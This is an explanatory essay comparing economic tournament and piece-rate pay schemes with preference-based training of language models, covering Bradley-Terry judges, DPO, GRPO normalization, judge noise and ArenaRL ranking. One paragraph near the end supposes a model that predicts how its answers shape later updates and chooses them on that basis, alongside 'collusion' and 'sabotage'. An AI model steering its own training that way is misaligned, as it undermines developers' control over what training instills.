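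Suppose a new machine raises θ from 1 to 1.5. Both workers raise their effort from 1 to 1.5, and average output rises from 1 to 2.25. The prizes stay the same, so pay per unit of output falls by 56%. The employer doesn't have to know about the machine or negotiate a new rate. Nalebuff and Stiglitz thought the critical weakness of piece rates was the cost and conflict of revising them. They compared the problem to grading a test of unknown difficulty, where a teacher can grade by percentile instead of guessing what score should earn an A.

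When a task becomes easier, risk-averse workers on a piece rate earn more for the same effort. Additional money then matters less to them, which weakens their incentive to work harder, and Nalebuff and Stiglitz found that they may even work less. A tournament removes this effect because an easier task doesn't raise average pay.

Effort also depends on whether the employer divides each worker's output by the group's average or subtracts the average from it. If the employer divides, the group is large and individual noise is negligible, effort stays the same however easy the task is. The machine makes an hour of Ada's work produce 50% more, but it also raises the average by 50%, so an extra hour adds no more to her pay than before. Subtracting the average preserves the incentive to do more when effort is more productive.

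Nalebuff and Stiglitz also showed a limit to Green and Stokey's result about large groups. When the shock changes the productivity of effort, a tournament generally cannot reproduce the incentives of an individual contract, even with a separate prize for every rank.

### What happened on chicken farms

Chicken farming in the United States provides field evidence, because growers in one area face similar weather and disease. A processing company typically owns the birds and supplies chicks, feed and veterinary care, while growers provide housing and labor. Knoeber and Thurman (1994), in *Testing the Theory of Tournaments*, studied growers whose pay depended on their performance relative to each other.

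*Turniertheorie* (Kirstein 2009), a lecture slide deck, describes the study's data and pay scheme. The data cover 75 growers and 1,174 flocks at one company from November 1981 to December 1985. The company measured performance mainly by the cost of chicks and feed per pound of live chicken. Until June 1984, it ranked flocks slaughtered within ten days of each other and divided them into quarters. For most of that time, growers in the bottom quarter received 2.6 cents a pound, and each higher quarter received 0.3 cents more than the one below it.

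In June 1984, the company stopped using ranks and began to adjust pay in proportion to the difference between a grower's cost and the group's average. A grower with average costs received 3.2 cents a pound, and nobody received less than 2.6.

Within each scheme, the company once raised everyone's pay without changing the rewards for doing better. In early 1982, it raised pay for the bottom quarter from 2.45 to 2.6 cents and raised pay for the higher quarters to match. In November 1984, it raised average pay from 3.2 to 3.4 cents and the minimum from 2.6 to 2.8. Performance did not change either time, as the theory predicts when the differences between prizes stay the same. It did change when the company replaced ranks with proportional adjustments. Weaker growers had more variable results under both schemes, although the theory predicted this only for the tournament. Kirstein suggests that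 the guaranteed minimum still protected weaker growers from the consequences of risky choices.

These results support the theory of incentives but do not measure how much noise comparison removed. In a later study of 75 growers over four years, *Don't Count Your Chickens*, Knoeber and Thurman (1995) concluded from simulations that the contracts transferred most of the growers' risk to the company, and that most of that risk came from changing prices. Hegde and Vukina (2003), in *Risk Sharing in Broiler Contracts*, estimated the transfer at nearly 84% of the risk that independent growers bear.

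But the pay formula removed the price risk by leaving out market prices, not by comparing growers. The company calculated costs with fixed weights instead of current prices, so paying growers against a fixed cost standard would have protected them from prices equally well. *Risk Sharing in Poultry Contracts* (Hegde, 2001) also gives 84% as the share of all risk that came from prices. If both descriptions are right, comparison accounts for little or none of the transfer.

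Comparison can remove the production risk that growers share, such as a change in temperature. Hegde and Vukina explain that comparing each grower's cost with the group's average takes almost all of this risk out of a grower's pay. A broken feeder or a collapsed roof still reduces the grower's pay, because these problems affect only one farm.

Comparison also exposes growers to a new risk. The group changes from one flock to the next, so the same performance earns less when the other growers happen to be good. The company in Knoeber and Thurman's study may have reduced differences in the strength of the competition. It gave better growers larger flocks, which tended to worsen their results, and it could influence who competed with whom through the timing of deliveries.

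This risk has become a political issue. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Contracts in Poultry Production* (2022) noted that contracts relieve growers of price risk and shared production risk, yet growers' incomes vary widely compared with those of other farm households. One reason is that their pay depends on how other growers perform.

Growers may also receive chicks or feed of different quality. Subtracting the group's average doesn't correct for this, because a weak batch of chicks harms only the grower who receives it. A rule that the US Department of Agriculture published in January 2025 would require companies to compare growers fairly. According to *FAQs for Poultry Grower Payments Systems and Capital Improvement Systems*, from the department's Agricultural Marketing Service, companies would not have to supply every grower with identical inputs. The rule was due to take effect on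 July 1, 2026, but the Service proposed a delay until December 31, 2027, and then issued a final rule delaying it (Agricultural Marketing Service, 2026).

### Should executives keep their luck?

A chief executive who owns shares in the company gets richer when the stock market rises, whether or not the company is well run. Some boards correct for this by comparing the company with others in its industry. Holmström discusses Bebchuk and Fried's 2004 argument that executives should not enjoy windfalls from a favorable economy. They appealed to the informativeness principle and recommended comparison with other companies to filter out luck.

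The variance calculation supports filtering out the common shock when a board evaluates executives. The board can average over many competitors, so the comparison adds little noise even if the common shock is modest. Holmström agrees that filtering is often justified, but he objects to applying it everywhere because it can change what executives decide to do.

His example is the oil industry. Executives don't control the price of oil, but they decide how their companies respond to it, so removing all its effects from their pay would distort investment. Suppose a board tries to remove them by valuing every barrel at $80, the average price over several years. A well that costs $90 a barrel to run is worth running when oil sells for $100, but each barrel it produces lowers the executive's measured performance by $10, which gives the executive a reason to close it.

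Many people also work hard to impress future employers. *Collective vs. Relative Performance Evaluation with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2024) argues that comparison can fail in this case because the factor that peers share may be talent. For example, a manager hires two people of identical but unknown ability, pays them a fixed salary and promises to tell future employers only the difference between their results. That difference contains no information about their ability, so neither has a reason to work hard.

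Yildirim derives how much of a peer's result a manager should include in a worker's rating, assuming that future employers see only that rating. Suppose two workers share the same talent, with a variance of 1, and each has individual noise with a variance of 4. A worker's incentive to work is how much one more unit of output raises employers' estimate of the worker's talent. By Yildirim's formula, this incentive is 0.20 if the rating uses only the worker's own result and zero if it subtracts the peer's full result. Adding about 26% of the peer's result gives the strongest incentive, 0.215, because the peer's result is further evidence of the talent they share.

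If the variance of individual noise is only 0.25, subtracting about 37% of the peer's result is better, and raises the incentive from 0.80 to 0.92. Noise that both workers share, for example from similar working conditions, also favors subtraction. A manager therefore has to know whether workers' results move together because of their circumstances or because of their talent. Yildirim suggests that this may explain why government agencies, where career prospects matter more than bonuses, prohibit relative evaluation.

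### When peers should share the reward

Comparison also adds noise when conditions that help one worker hurt the other. Suppose Ada sells umbrellas and Ben sells sunscreen, and a wet week raises her sales and lowers his by the same amount. Subtracting his sales from hers would double the effect of the weather. Adding his sales to hers would cancel it, so the employer should pay Ada more when Ben does well.

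Fleckinger and colleagues analyze this choice in a model where each worker either succeeds or fails. The workers don't mind risk, but the employer can't charge them for failing, so incentives are costly for a different reason than in Green and Stokey's model. Suppose effort costs a worker $10 and raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. The workers' luck is related through a number γ, which raises the chance that both succeed and the chance that both fail, and lowers the chance of each mixed result by the same amount.

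With γ = 0.1 and Ben working, Ada and Ben both succeed 46% of the time if she works and 34% if she doesn't. She succeeds alone 14% of the time if she works and 6% if she doesn't. Succeeding alone is therefore much stronger evidence that she worked, so the employer should pay the bonus only then. The table shows the lowest average pay per worker that makes both work, calculated from the model's formulas.

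| How luck is related | Bonus for own success | Bonus only for succeeding alone | Bonus only if both succeed | Tournament, ties decided by a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite (γ = −0.1) | $30.00 | $42.50 | $21.67 | $50.00 |
| Unrelated (γ = 0) | $30.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 | $50.00 |
| Similar (γ = 0.1) | $30.00 | $17.50 | $38.33 | $50.00 |

The tournament is expensive in every row because a coin toss decides ties, so the employer then pays a prize that has nothing to do with effort. It is attractive only when the employer can't measure success reliably. Fleckinger and colleagues consider a supervisor who sometimes records two failures as two successes, which wastes money on individual bonuses but doesn't affect the ranking. When luck is unrelated, the tournament in this example beats individual bonuses if the supervisor makes this mistake more than 71% of the time. When γ = 0.1, the threshold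 falls to 61%.

Workers can also affect each other's results directly. If two retailers sell the same product in the same town, each takes customers from the other. If they sell products that people use together, one retailer's promotion brings in customers for both. Fleckinger and colleagues show that, when the retailers' luck is unrelated, the employer should use relative rewards for those that compete and joint rewards for those that help each other. When Ada's effort helps Ben, his success is evidence that she worked, and paying her for his success also gives her a reason to help.

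Even when peers' results rise and fall together, joint rewards can work better than relative ones. Yildirim cites a 2012 paper by Fleckinger, which found that this can happen if results become more closely correlated when people work harder. Two successes together may then be better evidence of effort than one success alone. Joint rewards can also work better when workers can see each other's effort but their employer sees only the results.

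## Is training on a model's own answers really a tournament?

The Bradley-Terry model, which developers use to describe a judge's preferences, is a special case of Lazear and Rosen's formula for the chance of winning a tournament. But economists would call a training method a tournament only if it rewards an answer for winning. Many methods use comparisons only to measure quality, and then reward each answer for its own score.

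### One formula for workers and answers

In Lazear and Rosen's model, Ada beats Ben with probability G(μ_Ada − μ_Ben), where G describes the difference in their luck. To apply this to a language model, replace the workers with two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and replace their efforts with scores for quality, s(A) and s(B). A judge perceives each answer's quality as its score plus independent noise:

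perceived quality of A = s(A) + ε_A

The judge prefers whichever answer seems better, so A wins with probability G(s(A) − s(B)).

The Bradley-Terry model follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of a value below k is exp(−e^(−k)). Lagziel (2025), in *Minimal Effort in Micro-Founded Tullock Contests*, starts from Lazear and Rosen's tournament and derives the result for any number of contestants. For two answers, the steps are:

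- If A's noise is k, A wins when B's noise is below s(A) − s(B) + k. The chance of this is exp(−e^(−[s(A) − s(B)] − k)).
- To average over all values of k, substitute t = e^(−k). The average becomes the integral of exp(−t × (1 + e^(−[s(A) − s(B)]))) over t from zero to infinity.
- The integral equals 1 / (1 + e^(−[s(A) − s(B)])), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

If the noise is normal, the result is a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets the two side by side. In Thurstone's model, A wins with probability

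Φ([s(A) − s(B)] / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the noise. The table compares the two models when the noise has the same variance in both.

| Gap between scores | Chance that A wins, Gumbel noise | Chance that A wins, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 86.5% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 95.1% |
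| 5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |

The choice between Gumbel and normal noise makes little practical difference, and *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) also found close agreement in simulations of rankings. It would matter slightly to an employer. In the earlier example, where each unit of output sells for 1, a tournament with Gumbel noise needs a prize spread of 4 to produce the efficient effort. With normal noise of the same variance, it needs about 4.55, because close finishes are less common.

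Lazear and Rosen assumed a distribution of luck and used the formula to work out how hard people would try, whereas developers see who won and use it to infer the scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lets the noise have any scale τ, so the chance of winning depends on the score gap divided by τ. A gap of 2 with τ = 2 gives the same chance of winning as a gap of 1 with τ = 1, so a fitted score measures quality only relative to the judge's noise.

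The luck also arises in a different place. Ada's luck changes what she produces, but the text of an answer is already fixed when the judge reads it, so the noise comes from the judging. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that the formula is the same in both cases, but the interpretation can change. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) treats the noise as differences in taste between people. If that is right, an answer that wins 73% of its comparisons loses the other 27% because those judges prefer the alternative, rather than because of bad luck.

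### When a single score is not enough

Ada's output is one number, so if she produces more than Ben and Ben produces more than a third worker, Ada must also produce more than the third worker. Judges' majority preferences, however, can form a cycle. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example. A third of people rank three answers 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Two-thirds then prefer answer 1 to 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because answer 1 would have to score higher than itself.

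The Bradley-Terry model can fail even without such a cycle. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model requires A to beat C about 78% of the time. Real judges may choose A over C at a different rate. When the judge is itself a language model, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) adds a chance that it settles a comparison as if by tossing a coin. If this happens in 10% of comparisons, no answer can win more than 95% of the time, however good it is. A developer who fitted the Bradley-Terry model would then estimate a true score gap of 5 as about 2.8.

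The order of the answers is easier to recover than the size of the gaps between them. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, study a broad family of noise distributions, including the normal and the Gumbel, in which the better answer always wins more than half the time. Their method can therefore find the ranking without knowing the distribution, as long as it is given an upper limit on the variance. When the noise is large, halving the smallest gap that the ranking must get right requires roughly four times as many judgments.

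### Paying answers by the unit

Whether training is a tournament depends on what developers do with the comparisons. In the most established method, they fit a reward model and then reward each new answer for its own score. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, write the objective as

average score − β × (distance from the reference model)

The reference model is usually the policy before this stage of training. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the size of the penalty.

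Training with a reward model is close to a piece rate. Developers use comparisons to train the model, then reward each answer according to the score the model gives it. Other answers' scores don't affect that reward.

Zhang and Ranganath clarify how raising the average reward-model score differs from rewarding wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of winning, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability of winning. Raising the average score therefore raises the average log-odds of beating any fixed opponent, whereas a tournament rewards P itself. Suppose the opponent's score is 0. Raising an answer's score from 0 to 1 increases its chance of winning by 23 percentage points, but raising it from 3 to 4 increases that chance by only 3 points. The reward model gives one more unit of reward in both cases, while a tournament gives little reward for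 improving an answer that already wins nearly every time.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and developers impose no penalty, both objectives favor the same answers in the end. The difference between the objectives matters when training has to trade improvement on one prompt against improvement on another, or against the penalty.

The reward model scores answers only roughly. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modeling with a public ranking of chatbots, in which 130 models had taken part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. In reward modeling, an answer typically takes part in only one comparison, so the model has to estimate the answer's score from features it shares with other texts, much as an analyst might rate a new sports team from its players'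 records.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several answers, but the objective above also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling every score leaves the order unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β.

### Where direct preference optimization fits

Direct preference optimization also belongs with the piece rate, although it has no separate reward model. It uses the policy's own probabilities to define a score:

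implied score of A = β × log(policy's probability of A / reference model's probability of A)

An answer has a high implied score if the policy is more likely to write it than the reference model is. Training adjusts the policy so that these scores fit the recorded verdicts as well as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) explicitly connects this model with luck. If each answer's perceived reward has a Gumbel distribution centered on its implied score, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that one answer's perceived reward is higher than the other's.

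The method aims at the same policy as training with a fitted reward model, so it uses the recorded contests as evidence about quality, not to award prizes. But it can fail to reach that policy in a way that a piece rate would not. Zhang and Ranganath show that a better fit to the recorded pairs can come with a lower win rate.

For example, suppose the policy and the reference model both write the preferred answer 10% of the time and the rejected answer 10% of the time. Training lowers the policy's shares to 8% and 2%. With β = 1, the predicted chance that the judge picks the preferred answer rises from 50% to 80%, which fits the verdict better. But the policy now writes the preferred answer less often, and 10% of its probability has moved to other answers that may be worse than either. A reward model would give those answers their own scores.

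### Paying answers for winning

A second group of methods uses the result of the comparison as the reward. In *ArenaRL*'s round robin, each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In Nash learning from human feedback, the payoff is the probability that the judge prefers one policy's answer to another's. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes this equivalently as the win-rate margin, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) studies a version called Direct Nash Optimization. Because these methods don't need scores, they can use circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

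Comparisons between a model's own answers are tournaments in the economic sense, since the margin of victory doesn't affect the reward. Lazear and Rosen also assumed that a worker doesn't know who the opponent will be when choosing effort, and so competes against "the field." An answer likewise competes against whatever else the policy writes. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, proves that an answer's average reward is its win rate minus its loss rate against the current policy, and that the average update raises the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. Similarly, Lazear and Rosen's workers treat the opponent's effort as fixed when they choose their own.

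### Does subtracting the group's average create a tournament?

Group-relative methods subtract the group's average from each answer's score, which makes them look like relative performance evaluation. Gao and colleagues show that if each score depends on that answer alone, the subtraction only reduces the noise in the update and doesn't change the direction of the average update.

A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so if it writes only two answers, rewarding both cannot make both more probable. Suppose it writes A and B equally often, and they score 12 and 10. Even if training subtracts no baseline from the scores, A gains probability because it scores above the average of 11, and B loses probability because it scores below it. Scores of 17 and 15 would have the same effect on average.

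Answers therefore compete for probability even under a piece rate, whereas workers don't compete for pay, because Ada can earn more without Ben earning less. So training doesn't count as a tournament just because one answer becomes less likely when another improves. A better test is whether the rewards change when the leader's margin widens but the order stays the same.

The table does this for a policy that writes three answers equally often, with a judge that always prefers the higher score. Each row gives the average advantage of the best, middle and worst answer. A positive number means that training reinforces the answer.

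| What training rewards | Scores of 12, 10 and 8 | Scores of 20, 10 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Own score minus the policy's average | 2, 0, −2 | 7.33, −2.67, −4.67 |
| Wins minus losses against the policy | 0.67, 0, −0.67 | 0.67, 0, −0.67 |
| Score normalized in groups of two | 0.67, 0, −0.67 | 0.67, 0, −0.67 |
| Score normalized in very large groups | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 1.40, −0.51, −0.89 |

The wider margin has a large effect under the piece rate and none under the tournament. The effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation (normalization) depends on group size.

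### Why groups of two keep only the sign

Vojnovic and Yun explain the third row. Suppose a group contains two answers with different scores, r_i and r_j.

- Their average is (r_i + r_j) / 2, so the first answer is (r_i − r_j) / 2 above it.
- Both answers are equally far from the average, so the standard deviation is |r_i − r_j| / 2.
- Dividing the first quantity by the second gives (r_i − r_j) / |r_i − r_j|.

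The first answer's advantage is +1 if it scored higher than the second and −1 if it scored lower. If the scores are equal, Vojnovic and Yun set the advantage to zero. The update uses only the sign of the gap between the scores, even if the reward model measured its size precisely.

Averaged over many groups, the reward is twice the answer's win rate minus 1. Apart from these constants, this is the same payoff as in Nash learning from human feedback. Group-relative training with two answers is therefore a tournament, even when a reward model scores each answer separately.

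In a very large group, the average and the standard deviation barely depend on any one answer. The advantage is then close to

(answer's score − policy's average score) / policy's standard deviation

so the margin counts. For a given prompt, this works like a piece rate, but the rate differs between prompts. If the policy's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, each extra point of score is worth 10 units of advantage. If the standard deviation is 2, it is worth half a unit. A developer who wants a point to be worth the same on every prompt has to leave out the division.

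Groups of intermediate size limit how much a margin can count. If one answer pulls far ahead while the others stay level, its advantage approaches, but never exceeds, the square root of one less than the group size. This limit is 1 for two answers, about 1.7 for four, 2.6 for eight and 7.9 for 64, so an exceptional answer can receive a larger advantage in a larger group.

Rewards are relative even when answers are scored only as right or wrong, because a correct answer's advantage shrinks as more of the group is correct. In a group of eight, a correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one, 1 if four are correct, and 0.38 if seven are.

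### Matching the economic terms to training

The table matches the parts of the economic model to their counterparts in training.

| Economic term | Counterpart in training | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Contestant | One answer sampled from the policy | An answer makes no choices, and training changes the policy that writes all the answers |
| Effort | How much probability the policy gives to better answers | Training adjusts it after seeing results, whereas a worker chooses it beforehand |
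| Cost of effort | The penalty for moving away from the reference model | Developers set the penalty and can remove it |
| Measured output | The quality that the judge perceives | Developers can read the whole answer but may not know how good it is |
| Prize spread | The reward for winning minus the reward for losing | Only its size relative to the penalty matters for where training settles |
| Common shock | Anything that raises or lowers the judge's view of every answer to a prompt, such as leniency | It cancels only if it affects the compared answers equally |
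| Individual noise | The judge's inconsistency about one answer | It may reflect real disagreement between people |

The match between cost and penalty can be made exact enough for calculations. Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often, and developers train in groups of two with β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as a default in Hugging Face's training library. If the judge always prefers A, their conditions for a policy that has stopped changing imply that it writes A about 98% of the time. If the judge prefers A in only 60% of comparisons, the policy writes A about 91% of the time. To get back to 98%, the developers would have to divide β by five, much as an employer widens the prize spread when luck matters more.

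Hidden action has a weaker counterpart in training. Ada's employer sees her output but not her effort. A developer can read every word of an answer and compute how likely the policy was to write it, but often can't tell whether the answer is correct or useful, which is why a judge has to assess it.

### Reinforcement without foresight

Ada learns the prizes before she starts, predicts how effort will affect her chances and decides how hard to work. The training methods above don't require a model to do any of this, and the update only makes winning answers more probable.

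This matters most for behavior the policy rarely produces. Suppose a policy writes an excellent kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts. If answers are sampled in groups of eight, that kind would appear in about one group in 1,250, and training could reinforce it only in those groups. A worker who knew about an equally good technique could start using it as soon as the employer announced the prize.

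Training can still reach the outcome that economists predict for people who think ahead. Gao and colleagues show that the average update stops when every answer the policy still writes earns the same payoff relative to the group. Equilibrium in a game between the answers also requires this, since a contestant who could earn more with a different answer would switch.

They tested this with a 9-billion-parameter model that answered four-option prompts with a single letter, so they could read its probabilities exactly. The reward combined the quality of the chosen option with a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. The theory gave a formula for the final probabilities in 12 of the runs, and in all 12 the model's probabilities ended within a total of 0.018 of the prediction.

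But equilibrium requires more than this condition. A policy may settle on several equally good answers while giving a better one zero probability. A strategic contestant would switch to the better answer, but training never samples it. Yu proves that if the judge's order is consistent and the policy gives a better answer any positive probability, the update starts to reinforce it.

Real training may also fail to reach the outcome its rewards favor. Zhang and Ranganath trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters with several objectives, including average score and win rate, and varied the penalty and the source of the preference estimates. No objective was consistently best. On one dataset, the trained models' win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, so some had become worse. The reduction in a run's training loss predicted its win rate better than any choice about what to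 reward. Economists usually assume that contestants find their best response, so their theory does little to explain such failures.

### Which results apply to training?

A result about tournaments applies to training if it follows from how rewards are calculated, but not automatically if it depends on what a worker wants or expects.

| Result for workers | Does it hold for training? | Why |
|---|---|---|
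| Adding the same amount to every prize doesn't change effort | Yes | Equal rewards for all answers leave their probabilities unchanged on average |
| A shock that adds equally to all outputs doesn't affect a tournament | Yes | It leaves the order of the answers unchanged |
| More individual noise weakens incentives | Yes | The better answer wins less often, so its average reward is smaller |
| A small improvement matters most in a close contest | Yes | The chance of winning changes fastest when the scores are level |
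| A tournament and a piece rate produce the same efficient effort | No | The proof needs workers who weigh pay against effort and employers who compete to hire them |
| Risk-averse workers prefer one scheme to another | No | A policy has no wage and no dislike of risk |
| A tournament breaks down when luck matters too little | No | The breakdown happens because workers can save the cost of effort by giving up |

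The result for training in the last row is almost the opposite of Lazear and Rosen's. Yu shows that a policy that writes only the best answers is stable when the rewards involve no chance and training has no penalty. Ada can save effort by losing, which has no equivalent for an answer.

Vojnovic and Yun note that the game in Nash learning from human feedback has exactly one equilibrium when a penalty is added, so the penalty doesn't bring the problem back. Lazear and Rosen's equilibrium failed because each worker had to choose a single level of effort, but a policy spreads its probability over many answers and can shift it gradually.

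The calculations about noise also still apply, but for a different reason. Employers wanted steadier pay because workers were risk-averse, whereas developers want to reduce the variance of rewards because noisy rewards make each update less reliable. Training then needs more samples to learn the same thing. The formula for the best weight on Ben's output can therefore still be useful.

Applying the terms "collusion" and "sabotage" to training needs more care, because economists usually describe both as deliberate. Training could produce similar behavior without intent, but only if the policy happens to generate it and the comparison then rewards it. A model that could predict how its answers would affect later updates, and chose them on that basis, would be much closer to the strategic worker in economic theory.

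## Which noise cancels when a model's answers are compared?

A judge's score for an answer depends on more than the answer's quality. A simple model treats the score as a sum of five parts:

score = quality + prompt effect + leniency + answer bias + random error

- The prompt effect raises or lowers every answer to the same prompt, for example because the question is easy.
- Leniency is the judge's tendency to mark everything high or low.
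- Answer bias is extra credit for a feature that doesn't make the answer better, such as length.
- Random error is whatever changes when the judge scores the same answer again.

In the example below, A is the better answer and B is the longer one. The judge adds 0.2 points for every 100 words.

| Part of the score | A (200 words) | B (500 words) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 5.0 | 4.6 | +0.4 |
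| Prompt effect | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Leniency | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Length bias | +0.4 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Random error | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Score | 6.8 | 7.3 | −0.5 |

The prompt effect and leniency are common shocks, so they cancel in the difference between the scores, however large they are. Random error is individual noise and doesn't cancel, but the judge could score both answers many times and average it out. Repetition doesn't remove the length bias, which is the same every time, so B would still lead by 0.2 even without random error. The bias would cancel only if both answers had the same length.

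Leniency cancels only if it adds the same amount to both scores. If a generous judge gives full marks to every good answer, the differences between good answers disappear. If a judge scores each answer in a separate call and is more generous in some calls than in others, that variation acts as random error. Showing the judge both answers in one call may subject them to the same leniency, which is one reason a direct comparison could be more accurate than the difference between two separate scores.

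Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much of the variation in scores is shared by answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in its scores, and differences between answers to the same prompt accounted for 26%. The 74% includes real differences in answer quality from prompt to prompt as well as noise, and subtracting each prompt's average score removes both.

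The judge was worse at scoring differences between answers to the same prompt, which don't cancel when the answers are compared. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores across all the answers, but at only 0.27 within prompts. When it picked the best of four answers, it captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

Any method that subtracts the group's average removes the prompt effect and leniency, even if the judge scores each answer alone. The need to remove this noise is therefore not a reason to prefer a judge that compares answers directly.

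### Why developers subtract an average

Unlike Ada, a policy needs no insurance against risk. Developers subtract an average to make each update more reliable.

Suppose a policy writes A and B equally often, and they score 12 and 10. Training samples one answer and adjusts the policy's log-odds of writing A by

(score − baseline) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the log-probability of the sampled answer changes with those log-odds. It is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

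| Scores of A and B | Baseline | Update if A is sampled | Update if B is sampled | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 0 | +6.0 | −5.0 | +0.5 |
| 12 and 10 | 11 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 17 and 15 | 0 | +8.5 | −7.5 | +0.5 |
| 17 and 15 | 16 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Without a baseline, training reinforces whichever answer it samples, and A gains only on average. An easier prompt, which adds 5 to both scores, makes the updates vary even more. With the average score as the baseline, every sample moves the policy toward A by the same amount. The average update is +0.5 in every row.

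The baseline cannot change the average update because a policy's probabilities always add up to 1. If some answers become more likely, others must become less likely by the same total amount, so the average of the slopes, weighted by each answer's probability, is zero. Multiplying every slope by the same baseline leaves that average at zero.

This argument requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer. A group's average includes that answer's own score, but this only shrinks the update without changing its direction. In a group of eight, an answer's distance from the group's average is exactly 7/8 of its distance from the average of the other seven.

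Length bias can't cancel in this way. It is part of the sampled answer's own score, so it changes the average direction of training as well as the noise around it.

### How division turns small errors into large rewards

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, a step that the variant Dr. GRPO leaves out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as what changes the objective. Because the standard deviation depends on the sampled answer's own score, the proof that the average direction stays the same no longer applies, as *Cord* (2026) points out. In experiments with a diversity bonus, Gao and colleagues found that the division moved the probabilities at which training settles by up to 0.19.

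Division also hides how far apart the answers were:

| Scores of four answers | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.224 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.81, 0.82, 0.83, 0.84 | 0.011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

If the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.01, it hardly matters in the first group but could explain all the differences in the second, yet training updates the model equally strongly on both.

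*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models how often random error flips the sign of an answer's advantage. If each score has an independent error with variance σ², subtracting the average of G answers leaves an error with variance σ²(1 − 1/G). Suppose a group has eight answers and the error is as large as the true spread in quality. An answer one standard deviation better than average then gets a positive advantage 86% of the time, and an answer half a standard deviation better gets one only 70% of the time. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change these signs, but without it, errors in a closely matched group would cause only small updates.

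*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of models that recommend items, reports an extreme case. The reward was the share of people who had named a recommended item. If only one list in a group contained an item that anyone had named, that list earned the same advantage whether one person in 40 had named the item or all 40 had. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. But a different model trained successfully with a control on length, and dividing by each group's standard deviation improved its results, so the amplification risks failure but does not always cause it.

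Rewarding ranks doesn't solve this problem by itself. If eight answers receive evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0, the top-ranked answer always has an advantage of 1.53, even if all eight are equally good. In that case, error and bias determine which answers rank higher. Ranking helps only if the judge puts the answers in a more accurate order than separate scores would.

### Five ways to rank eight travel plans

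Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba developed ArenaRL in January 2026 because they believed that comparing answers would rank them more accurately than scoring them individually. They found that a judge's scores vary about as much when it scores the same answer repeatedly as they do between different answers. This may understate the problem, because the variation between answers already includes the judge's random error. If the two were equal, random error would explain all the variation between answers. But the measurement comes from a single example query, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

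They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips with tools such as map search and train timetables. A judge model, Qwen3-Max, read two attempts side by side, including the reasoning and the tool calls, and scored both. Zhang and colleagues converted the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards and tested five ways to produce it:

- **Round robin.** The judge compares every pair.
- **Anchor.** The model writes one plan by always choosing the most likely next word, and the judge compares each of the others with it.
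- **Seeded elimination.** The anchor comparisons provide a provisional ranking. A knockout follows in which the highest-ranked plan first meets the lowest-ranked.
- **Double elimination.** The draw is random, and a plan goes out after two defeats.
- **Swiss system.** Plans with the same record meet in each of three rounds.

The table gives the share of test cases, excluding ties, in which judges preferred the trained model's plan to a reference plan from a strong commercial model.

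| Ranking method | Comparisons for eight plans | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | About 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

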